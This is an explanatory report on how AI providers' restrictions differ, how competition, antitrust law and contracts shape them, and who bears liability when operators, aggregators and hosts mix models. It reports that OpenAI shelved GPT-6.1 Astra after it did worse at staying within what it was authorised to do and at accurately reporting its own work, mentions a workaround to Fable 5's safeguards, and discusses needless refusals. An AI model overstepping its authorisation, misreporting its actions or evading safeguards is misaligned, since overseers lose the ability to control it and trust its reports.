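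Developers agree less about sexual content. The safety frameworks don't cover it, and Grok was editing photographs of real women into sexual images as recently as January 2026. Many companion apps allow sexual conversation, sometimes with few checks.

The providers also have different rules about who may use their chatbots, which affects how easily a teenager can reach such material. Anthropic admits only adults, whereas OpenAI allows teenagers and restricts accounts that seem to belong to them. Google lets parents give children under 13 supervised access. None of the four companies in the McGill audit verified a new user's age at sign-up, so a 15-year-old could use any of the apps by entering a false date of birth.

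On political questions, the main known difference is between Chinese models and those from other countries. Weidener and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pan and Xu, which found that Chinese models refused politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than the others did. DeepSeek's models may therefore be among the stricter ones on Chinese politics, while being among the most lenient on proteins. If a Chinese model refuses a political question, the user can presumably get an answer from an American or European one, if it is available where they live.

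## Whether competition weakens restrictions

Competition could narrow the differences between providers' rules. Strict providers might loosen theirs to keep users, or lenient ones might tighten theirs because customers prefer a company they trust. The differences may also be useful, since a researcher or novelist needlessly refused by one model can turn to another.

### How restrictions could erode

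Williams and colleagues worry that companies could enter a sudden "race to the bottom" once they judge their own risks against their competitors' models. If one company drops a safeguard, the others drop it too to avoid a disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. Williams and colleagues consider this possible in such a competitive market unless a government steps in. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor would limit how far it weakened its safeguards, but OpenAI could still weaken them to just above the competitor's level.

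Standards could also fall slowly, as several companies make small reductions and nobody tracks the total. A company might start this unintentionally. Under the framework it published in 2025, Meta weighed benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. Williams and colleagues point out that this could lead Meta to release a model with weaker safeguards, which other companies might then use as a baseline. Public anger might restrain a company that suddenly dropped its safeguards, but people have less to react to when the decline is gradual.

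With everyday refusals, the pressure comes more directly from lost users. Kireyev argues that refusals drive customers away from companion apps, role-play sites and customer-service bots. He cites a 2020 study in which about 45% of long-term departures from a chatbot followed a single failure to make progress, though such failures aren't the same as refusals. An operator can apply Kireyev's method to its logs for about $9 per 30,000 conversations.

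The operator has no comparable way to measure how much harm those refusals prevented. A manager who sees only the lost users has a reason to choose a more lenient model. The operator can't retrain the provider's model, but it can switch to another provider, so the original provider eventually faces pressure from lost sales.

Providers also cite competitors' models when they object to restrictions imposed from outside. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. In a statement reproduced in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, it objected that the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find without any workaround. Anthropic may well have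 been right about those flaws, but if every provider can make this objection, the weakest safeguards on the market become the standard for all of them.

So far, the record doesn't show restrictions steadily weakening. In RefusalBench, a test of biology requests by Weidener and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as the previous version. The clearest case of weakening is probably Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its implied promise to pause, which it defended partly on the grounds that other developers would carry on regardless. But this was one company changing a promise about future models, not several companies loosening restrictions in response to one another.

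### Whether safety sells

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that strong safeguards can also bring commercial advantages. A company known for safety may earn a "trust premium" that attracts customers, partners and staff. It may have more influence over future regulation if it already does what regulators are likely to require. A good safety record also helps protect its reputation after an accident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

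Customers can only reward what they notice, however. They can easily see that one model refused a request and another answered it, but it is much harder to show that one model is less likely to contribute to a rare disaster, because most models never will. If a disaster does happen, people may lose trust in AI generally, so the harm would fall partly on the careless company's more careful competitors.

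The effect of competition also depends on whom a safeguard protects. A hospital that buys a model for its doctors wants it to get doses right, because a mistake would hurt the hospital's own patients. The hospital gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon, and it may lose time when the filter blocks legitimate work. The market should therefore reward safeguards against accidents more than safeguards against misuse.

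Some critics doubt that Anthropic's safety measures hurt its business much. Stratechery argues that the company's safety decisions tend to suit its business. For example, the 30-day data retention it requires for Fable 5 would give it valuable training data if it abandoned its promise not to train on that data. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. A safeguard can be useful even if it is also profitable. But a leading company can be cautious with less risk to its business than a struggling one, so Anthropic's success is weak evidence that others would profit from the same approach.

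Customers' trust also depends on knowing what a provider restricts. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model would give less effective help to anyone building an advanced language model, without telling the user when this happened. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In response to public criticism, it decided to keep the restriction but disclose it, by passing such requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and telling the user.

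By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought it was enough to invest in safety while racing ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom and argued that companies must make their models more capable at a slower pace.

### The case for differing rules

Every provider's rules mistakenly block some harmless work. One argument for letting rules differ is that a customer blocked by one provider, such as a novelist writing a violent scene, a biologist studying a human protein or an analyst taking malware apart, can switch to another that allows the work. Under a common standard, every provider would block the same harmless work.

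Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, examined what such a standard could do to the market. From users' votes on LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, they estimated a discrete choice model, a statistical description of how people pick one option from several. In the standard form of such a model, the probability that a user picks model j is

P(j) = e^u(j) ÷ (the sum of e^u(k) over all available models k)

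Here u(j) is the value the user places on model j's reply, and e is about 2.718. A better reply raises u, and a refusal lowers it. Researchers find the values that best fit people's choices. Kireyev and Vitorino's version covers whether users send a risky prompt and which model serves them best, given that it might refuse. They used it to work out how refusal policies affect market shares.

Researchers found that proprietary models gave better replies and held larger market shares, but also refused more often, so weaker open-source models could compete for the risky prompts they turned away. If all models had to follow the same policy, the proprietary ones could gain market share.

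Suppose users value a proprietary model's replies at 2 and an open model's at 1. When both answer, the proprietary model gets e² ÷ (e² + e¹) of the requests, or about 73%. Suppose also that out of 100 requests, 80 are harmless and 20 are risky. The proprietary model refuses all the risky ones, and those users go to the open model.

| Rule | Proprietary model | Open model | Proprietary model's share |
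|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proprietary model refuses risky requests | 58 | 42 | 58% |
| Both refuse, and users drop the risky requests | 58 | 22 | 73% |
| Both answer everything | 73 | 27 | 73% |

In this example, a common rule increases concentration whether it is strict or lenient. The open model loses its advantage because the rules no longer differ.

A model of this kind can show which requests could help lenient competitors win users and in which direction a common rule might push the market, but it is less reliable for estimating how far. LMArena votes reflect only the replies, whereas real customers' choices also depend on price, habit and which app already has information about them.

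The pattern of strict proprietary models and lenient open ones may also be out of date. In RefusalBench, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model, while Google's proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly lenient. Large companies may now have some of the opportunity that Kireyev and Vitorino attribute to open-source models.

Market shares also can't be used to judge whether the extra choice does any good. Risky prompts come from novelists and from people stalking a former partner, and competing for the stalkers' business benefits nobody else. The argument for letting models have different rules is therefore strongest for requests that mostly come from people with legitimate work, and weakest for plainly harmful requests.

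A model of users' choices doesn't by itself predict how providers will respond. A strict provider loses business when it refuses risky requests, so it has a reason to loosen its rules to win that business back. If it does, the differences between providers' rules disappear and the restrictions weaken. Kireyev and Vitorino's results thus help explain both the benefits of differing rules and the competitive pressure that could make the rules more alike.

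### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the following dates from a later court opinion:

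- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- 24 February: Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days.
- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk.
- 6 March: The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

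After OpenAI took the deal that Anthropic had walked away from, some consumers switched from ChatGPT to Claude. Clark writes in *The End of LLM Loyalty* that 1.5 million did so quickly, but gives no source. Even if all of them were American, they would be only about 2% of the roughly 80 million US adults who used ChatGPT each week, judging by the Ipsos survey from that March.

The polling figures are a little more reliable. The rise in Claude's weekly use that Epoch AI found in March would amount to nearly 4 million American adults. But with around 2,000 people in a survey, chance could account for much of that rise, and some of the new users probably kept using ChatGPT.

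Clark also cites the Ramp AI Index, which showed more businesses using Anthropic than OpenAI for the first time in April 2026. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the dispute, but Clark names performance as another major reason for switching. Businesses may have switched because they preferred Claude for tasks such as coding.

These figures suggest that taking a stand on safety can coincide with commercial success. But the consumers who moved to Claude gave up nothing, because ordinary users don't need a model for autonomous weapons. Their reaction doesn't show that they would stay with a provider that often refused their own requests.

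The Pentagon could do more than an ordinary dissatisfied customer. It replaced Anthropic as its supplier and also barred defence contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI.

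Anthropic lost the other case. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

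Anthropic kept its restrictions despite losing a large customer, which is evidence against the claim that competition always weakens them. Whether the restrictions prevented any military use depends on what limits, if any, OpenAI kept in its own contract, because the Pentagon could turn to another capable supplier. Other providers have also seen that refusing can lose them a large customer, and may be less willing to refuse.

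### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the problem was safety. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model kept to what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it properly reported what it had done.

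OpenAI's decision not to launch the model shows that competition doesn't always push companies to release whatever they have. Customers have their own reasons not to want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI was also still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face break-in, and another incident could have been very damaging. The decision therefore fits the idea that the market rewards safeguards against a model's own mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence that the market rewards refusals that protect strangers from misuse.

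The commercial cost may also have been modest, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic made a similar sacrifice that month. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide. Another company with the same test results, or OpenAI in a worse financial position, might choose differently.

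### Why providers can't simply agree on common limits

If every company fears losing customers by acting alone, they could all adopt the same limits, but antitrust law makes this risky in the United States. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when the benefits are clear.

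Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning they don't consider the companies' justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a classic example.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applied these rules to a joint pause in AI development, the hardest case. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

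| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead | Practical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Others can continue, so one company's pause achieves little |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still limits another's output | Companies may still fear years of litigation |
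| The companies formally agree to pause together | High, because a court could treat the agreement as illegal per se | The promises and checks that make the pause work also help prove the agreement |
| Congress requires a pause when models reach set thresholds | Largely disappears | Congress has passed no such law |

An agreement to refuse certain requests would restrict much less than a pause, but it could raise the same problem. If the leading providers agreed not to help with a type of security research, customers who wanted that help would lose the benefit of competition among those providers. An agreement to refuse plainly criminal requests would presumably be easier to defend, since no lawful customer would lose anything.

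Even under the rule of reason, companies can't count on safety as a defence. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, about an engineering association that banned its members from competing on price when they bid for work. The association argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results.

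Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the cost of testing this in court. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

Some forms of cooperation are safer, such as developing safety tests together or trying to break each other's safeguards. Companies that do this would still compete on their own strengths, according to Lawfare. Such work could help a provider find a weakness in its filters, but it wouldn't stop a competitor from removing its own filters.

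The legal risk became more concrete on 18 September 2026, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

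Much of the case rests on public statements by the companies' leaders. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The companies could reply that publicly supporting an idea is not the same as agreeing to carry it out, and Felstead's analysis suggests this distinction would matter a great deal.

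The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", though not to a company slowing down by its own decision, and argue that a competitive market allows for responsibility and real progress. This resembles the case for differing rules, since both assume that customers do better when companies make their own choices. The argument works well for needless refusals, which give customers a reason to switch, but less well for harm to strangers, which customers don't suffer themselves.

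Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and, in his essay, asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations between companies. Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin work. The plaintiffs don't oppose companies asking for an exemption.

Felstead favours something narrower than a general exemption, with conditions that would prevent companies from using safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. Federal agencies could publish guidance on when they would apply the rule of reason to joint safety measures, but this might not protect companies from lawsuits by state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the subscribers. A law that set minimum standards would avoid most of the problem, because a company that obeys a legal requirement isn't conspiring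 with its competitors.

Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. An exemption without public oversight would let the companies decide which limits to share, and they might prefer those that hurt smaller competitors most. But public oversight faces resistance from President Donald Trump, who has rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

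## Who is responsible when an intermediary changes instructions or mixes models

Even if every provider adopted the same limits, many users would still reach the models through other companies. An operator can tell a model to play a devoted girlfriend who never breaks character. An aggregator can then send the user's next message to another company's model. If the user is harmed, each company can truthfully say that it controlled only part of what happened.

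### Four possible answers

The case for holding the provider responsible is that it made the model and knows more than anyone else about how the model fails. It can fix a fault once for every app built on the model and cut off operators that misuse it. It can also usually afford to pay compensation. But a provider often doesn't know whether an app's users are accountants or teenagers. If it were responsible for every app, it would probably ban whole categories of use, even for careful operators. It also can't cut off anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

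The operator chooses what the model is used for, and a model that summarises invoices well may be dangerous as a companion for a lonely teenager. The operator also writes the system prompt, sets the age rules and, as the study app showed, may be the only party that can connect a whole conversation to a particular person. But the operator can't inspect the model's training, and a small operator may not know how to test for rare failures.

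If one account asks five providers' models for the same attack code until one complies, only the aggregator could see the whole series. OpenRouter could technically read the requests, since its *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) lets it run customers' inputs through a model that sorts them into categories for its public rankings. But it doesn't link those categories to an account unless the customer has opted in to logging, so it would otherwise have to give up part of its privacy promise to notice the series of refusals.

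The remaining answer is to hold each company responsible in proportion to its control and knowledge. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that gives them a reason to prevent it. Under this approach, an operator would be responsible for a dangerous system prompt, a host for data it failed to protect, and a provider for a model that breaks the provider's published rules.

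This is the fairest of the four, but it depends on someone being able to reconstruct what happened. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, points out that end-users may lack both the bargaining power and the technical access to examine the supply chain above them, while suppliers reasonably argue that they are only one link in it. If nobody can show which link failed, the injured person may get no compensation.

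### What operators may change

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how much an operator can alter their models' behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then instructions from the developer (OpenAI's name for the operator), then those from the user. Defaults come last and apply only if nobody has asked for something else.

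A developer can give the model a persona, limit it to mathematics homework or tell it not to reveal full solutions, even if the student asks for them. The developer can't authorise sexual content involving children or practical help with a weapon of mass destruction, because those prohibitions belong to the highest level.

The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 compares the operator to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. For example, an airline might not want its assistant to discuss the weather, in case customers take the answer as a prediction of delays. The more harmful an instruction could be, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Operators can also loosen some defaults, such as the one against crude language.

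The constitution reserves several protections for users that an operator can't remove. Claude should:

- tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere
- point them to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk
- never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks
- never manipulate users psychologically against their own interests
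- refuse to help with clearly illegal actions against them, such as collecting their data unlawfully.

The first of these deliberately makes switching easier. Anthropic evidently thinks leaving a user stuck with an app that won't help is worse than sending them to a competitor. An operator may keep the underlying model's name confidential, though Claude shouldn't directly deny being Claude.

These documents divide responsibility sensibly, because the provider keeps control of the few behaviours that would be dangerous in almost any app. But they describe what providers train their models to do, and training doesn't always succeed. They also cover only each provider's own products. When a router moves a conversation from Claude to an open-weight model, the system prompt usually goes with it, but without Anthropic's protections for users. An instruction that was harmless with Claude, because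 Claude would have overridden it in an emergency, may be dangerous with the new model.

### How contracts pass the rules down

Providers use flow-down terms, contract clauses that require an intermediary to pass the provider's rules on to its own customers. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business may build products on Claude, but both the business and its users must follow Anthropic's usage policy. The users normally sign nothing with Anthropic, so in practice Anthropic enforces the policy through the business, which is responsible for all activity under its account and can lose access if a user breaks the policy.

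The business must also decide whether Claude's answers suit its purpose, including whether a human should check them. It must warn users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. If Anthropic asks, the business must help verify its own identity and what it uses the service for. It may not resell the service without Anthropic's express approval.

Anthropic and the operator generally limit their liability to each other to the fees the operator paid in the previous 12 months. An operator that paid $24,000 in that period could recover at most $24,000 from Anthropic, however large its losses. This limit doesn't apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's costs when an outsider sues.

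The customer's indemnity covers outsiders' claims related to anything the customer or its users submitted to the model, including the customer's system prompt, and claims related to use that broke the usage policy. If a family won $2 million from Anthropic over a companion app's harmful instructions, Anthropic could try to recover the whole sum from the app's operator. The indemnity excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violations of law, wilful misconduct or breach of contract, and the operator could argue that these exclusions apply.

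Anthropic indemnifies operators only against intellectual property claims. The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim comes from combining Claude with technology from other sources, so an operator that mixes models may have less protection even against these claims.

Using an aggregator adds another contract. OpenRouter's enterprise customers must accept each model provider's terms before using its model, and they are solely responsible for any violation. After a violation, either OpenRouter or the provider can suspend them, possibly without notice, and they have to settle the matter with the provider. An operator whose fallback list includes models from four providers must therefore follow four sets of rules, which may differ on sexual content, medical advice or minimum age.

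The app's user, at the end of the chain, accepts the operator's terms and probably never sees the other contracts. Each party can enforce its contract only to the extent that it can find out what the other party is doing.

| Promise | Who relies on it | How well they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The app's users will follow the provider's policy | Provider | Partly. Filters can examine requests, but rarely show who sent them |
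| The operator has accepted each model's terms | Aggregator | It can record the acceptance, but not whether anyone read the terms |
| The host won't store prompts | Aggregator, operator and user | Hardly at all, except by planting traceable bait in prompts |
| A customer's private deployment of a model won't store prompts | Aggregator | OpenRouter records the customer's declaration and doesn't verify it |
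| The named model wrote the reply | Operator | Only statistically, by comparing many replies |
| The app's instructions are safe | User | Almost never, because users can't see the system prompt |

Some intermediaries acknowledge that they can't always verify who handles a prompt or what happens to it. Tangle, a small gateway to AI models, says in its help page *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* that the companies it routes to self-report which provider they use. Tangle can't verify these reports, so it excludes those companies from requests that require zero retention. When OpenRouter can't establish a host's data policy, it assumes that the host both stores prompts and trains on them.

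Age limits are just as hard to pass down. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded on 1 September 2026 that OpenRouter had raised its minimum age from 13 to 18. OpenRouter can easily tell its account holders about the limit, but a 15-year-old using a companion app built on OpenRouter has no account there, so OpenRouter must rely on the app to know users' ages.

### What Australia found at companion apps

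Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has learned more about how intermediaries operate than most outsiders can. On 16 October 2025, it legally required four companion services, Chai, Chub AI, Nomi and Character.AI, to explain how they had protected children from July to September that year. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes operators mixing models from many sources without checking all of them.

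| Service | Models it used, as shares of its total | Staff assigned to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chai | 44% its own, 22% unmodified commercial models, 33% commercial models already fine-tuned for a purpose | 6.5 |
| Chub AI | All fine-tuned and shared by online communities | 0 |
| Nomi | 17% its own, 67% unmodified commercial models, 17% community models | 0 of 7 staff |
| Character.AI | 33% its own, 52% fine-tuned commercial models, 15% community models | 37 |

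It is uncertain whether Nomi's proprietary models can be called its own. The company told eSafety that it did no initial training of them, so they presumably started as another developer's models.

Chub AI didn't check users' messages for signs of self-harm on any model. It didn't filter the models' output either, and relied on choosing models it believed were less likely to produce adult content. Nomi didn't check messages for self-harm on half of its models, including its own, and didn't check the output of half of its models for new child abuse material. Character.AI reported filtering users' messages on every model, which suggests that an operator can apply safeguards to every model in a mixed collection if it spends enough.

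A safeguard can disappear when one company hands part of the work to another, as happened with Chai. It relied on an outside partner to host one of its own models and provide the safety mechanisms. According to Chai, the partner checked what users sent but not what the model wrote, although Chai did check the output of the models it hosted itself.

Chai also used switching as a safeguard. When its software flagged a message as inappropriate, Chai switched to a model trained to answer such messages. eSafety lists Chai among the services that didn't direct users to help when they detected self-harm, although Chai stated that the replacement model offered resources and tried to calm the situation. eSafety didn't test the apps, so it can't resolve this discrepancy from the companies' answers.

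The percentages count models rather than conversations. A model that handles 1% of an app's chats counts as much as one that handles 90%, so half of Nomi's models could have handled far more or less than half of its users' chats. The findings are also more than a year old. Character.AI has since ended its chats for Australian users under 18, and Chai has stopped offering free access in Australia.

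Chub AI withdrew from Australia instead. Before it left, it responded to some Australian users' searches with a message that the law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN" (software that can hide a user's location). An operator like that won't reliably enforce anyone else's rules.

eSafety accepts that a company using other developers' models may not know what went into their training. It nevertheless holds that such a company retains "the ability, and responsibility" to filter what users send and to check what comes back. This is a good argument for making the operator responsible first. Filtering doesn't require access to the model's training, and the operator is in a position to do it for every model it uses.

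### The same model on different hosts

An operator that tests a model on one host may get something different from another host. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured open-weight models across hosts, using data from the last quarter of 2025. Of the 29 hosts studied, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1. For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price, so customers could not easily tell from the price that the services differed.

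Speed, reliability and maximum conversation length varied far more between hosts. On some hosts fewer than 0.3% of requests were slow, while on others close to 5% were. Some failed requests returned the code that normally means success, with a reply that was empty or contained an error message. Software that receives such a reply can't easily tell whether the host broke down, a filter blocked the answer or the model generated nothing.

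If a host accepts only a short conversation, the app may have to drop older messages, possibly including one in which the user said they felt suicidal. If an operator's software treats every empty reply as a technical fault, it might send a blocked request to a more lenient model.

Li and colleagues didn't measure refusals or establish that each host was running exactly the released model. A host can compress a model to save computing power, fine-tune it, add filters or rewrite prompts while keeping the model's name. Several of the researchers also work for the company whose routing service supplied the data.

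Researchers can test for such changes by sending the same prompts many times to a host and to a trusted copy of the model, then checking whether the two sets of replies could plausibly come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this for Meta's Llama models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) and found that 11 of 31 services gave replies that differed statistically from those of the original weights. Such a difference may be harmless, but it makes a developer less sure that its safety tests apply wherever the model's name appears. The host that made the change is the obvious party to hold responsible, but someone has to detect the change first.

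### Prompt theft at three hosts

In 2026 the security company Dragos found a way to check whether AI services keep prompts private, a promise that customers normally take on trust. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported that his team had sent AI services about two million prompts, each baited with a unique web link and working keys to an empty AWS account. If someone followed the link or tried the keys, Dragos could tell which prompt that person had read.

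*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests ran from July to November and exposed break-ins at three hosts. The earliest dated from mid-July, but none of the hosts knew until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, intruders took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. They tried some of the stolen keys within hours and searched for further credentials. The hosts were processing real customers' requests at the same time, so the intruders almost certainly took those too.

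Some of the stolen prompts were labelled zero-retention, meaning the host must not keep the text after answering. That doesn't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive, so a host could have honoured its contract and still exposed its customers' prompts.

In other cases nobody had broken in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) recounts that sellers on one marketplace, which sends each request to the cheapest seller, could switch on logging and keep the prompts. Dragos didn't name the marketplace. It also found that one Chinese lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection.

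The developer MiniMax later acknowledged that its security software had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them and visited some of them. It said it had disabled this on the routes it had identified and had found no sign that prompts or replies reached outsiders, apart from the visits to those links. The software may have been an honest security measure, but storing the links broke the expectation that nobody would keep any part of a zero-retention request.

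On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, in some cases only as a precaution. An endpoint is one host's offering of one model. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named its three companies, so they may not be the same ones. The tests found no break-in at OpenRouter.

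OpenRouter's response supports giving aggregators some of the responsibility. It was able to protect customers across its whole service within days, which no single operator could have done. But it acted only after outsiders had found the problem with a fairly simple method, which it is now adapting to run its own tests continually. An aggregator that sells zero retention as a feature could reasonably have been expected to test it earlier.

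The software developer Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, concludes that customers must allow only hosts they vouch for themselves. He describes the leaks as hosts breaking their promises, not as a security breach. That description fits the links and the resellers better than the three break-ins, where choosing a host carefully would have done little good because the host didn't know that intruders were inside.

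People can be affected by a host they have never heard of. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at the host Fireworks AI exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking app. Together AI, another host, published a notice, *Security event* (2026), about leaked prompts from June and July. The affected users had presumably agreed to an app's privacy policy, and would have had to find out for themselves which other companies received their text.

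### Negligence and defective products

Contracts determine how companies split the cost of damages, but they don't usually stop an injured person who never signed them from suing any of the companies involved. In the United States, that person would mostly rely on tort law, which provides compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract and varies by state. The two main types of claim are negligence and product liability.

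To prove negligence, the person has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. A well-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is required when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss.

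Suppose a companion app could check its models' output for $60,000 a year, which would lower the yearly chance of a serious injury costing $5 million from 3% to 1%. The expected saving would be 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000 a year, more than the check costs, so leaving it out would be careless. These figures are invented, and real courts rarely do the sum so explicitly. More than one company can fail this test. For example, a provider that could scan the app's system prompt for a few dollars might also be careless if it didn't.

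An operator can't avoid responsibility for its chatbot by treating it as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a modest sum of money, not an injury.

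Under product liability law, a seller can be liable for a defective product even if the seller was careful. When the alleged defect is in the design, though, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, a test close to the one for negligence. Companies have also disputed whether software is a product.

A provider whose model runs inside someone else's app resembles the supplier of a component. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary that many courts consult, makes a component supplier liable in two situations:

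- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise, the maker of a sound part doesn't have to check that its customers' designs are safe. A company that sells good switches isn't liable just because a customer builds an unsafe heater with them.

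Applied to AI, this rule would protect a provider that only sells access to a general-purpose model, but it would offer less protection to one whose engineers helped tune the model for a companion app. A model's failure to follow its provider's published rules might also be evidence of a defect in the component. If a provider announces that its model will always give safety information when a life is at risk, and an ordinary system prompt switches this off, the provider can't easily blame the operator alone.

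Providers that run their own models keep more control than component manufacturers do, which is a reason to give them more responsibility. A switch manufacturer loses control of a part when it leaves the factory, but these providers can examine requests as they arrive, update the model overnight and suspend an operator the same day. The developer of an open-weight model is closer to the switch manufacturer, since it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

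The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles some of these questions for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and allows claims against the makers of both the finished product and any defective component. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not. These powers would matter a great deal when only the defendant has a record of the conversation.

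### The claims against Google

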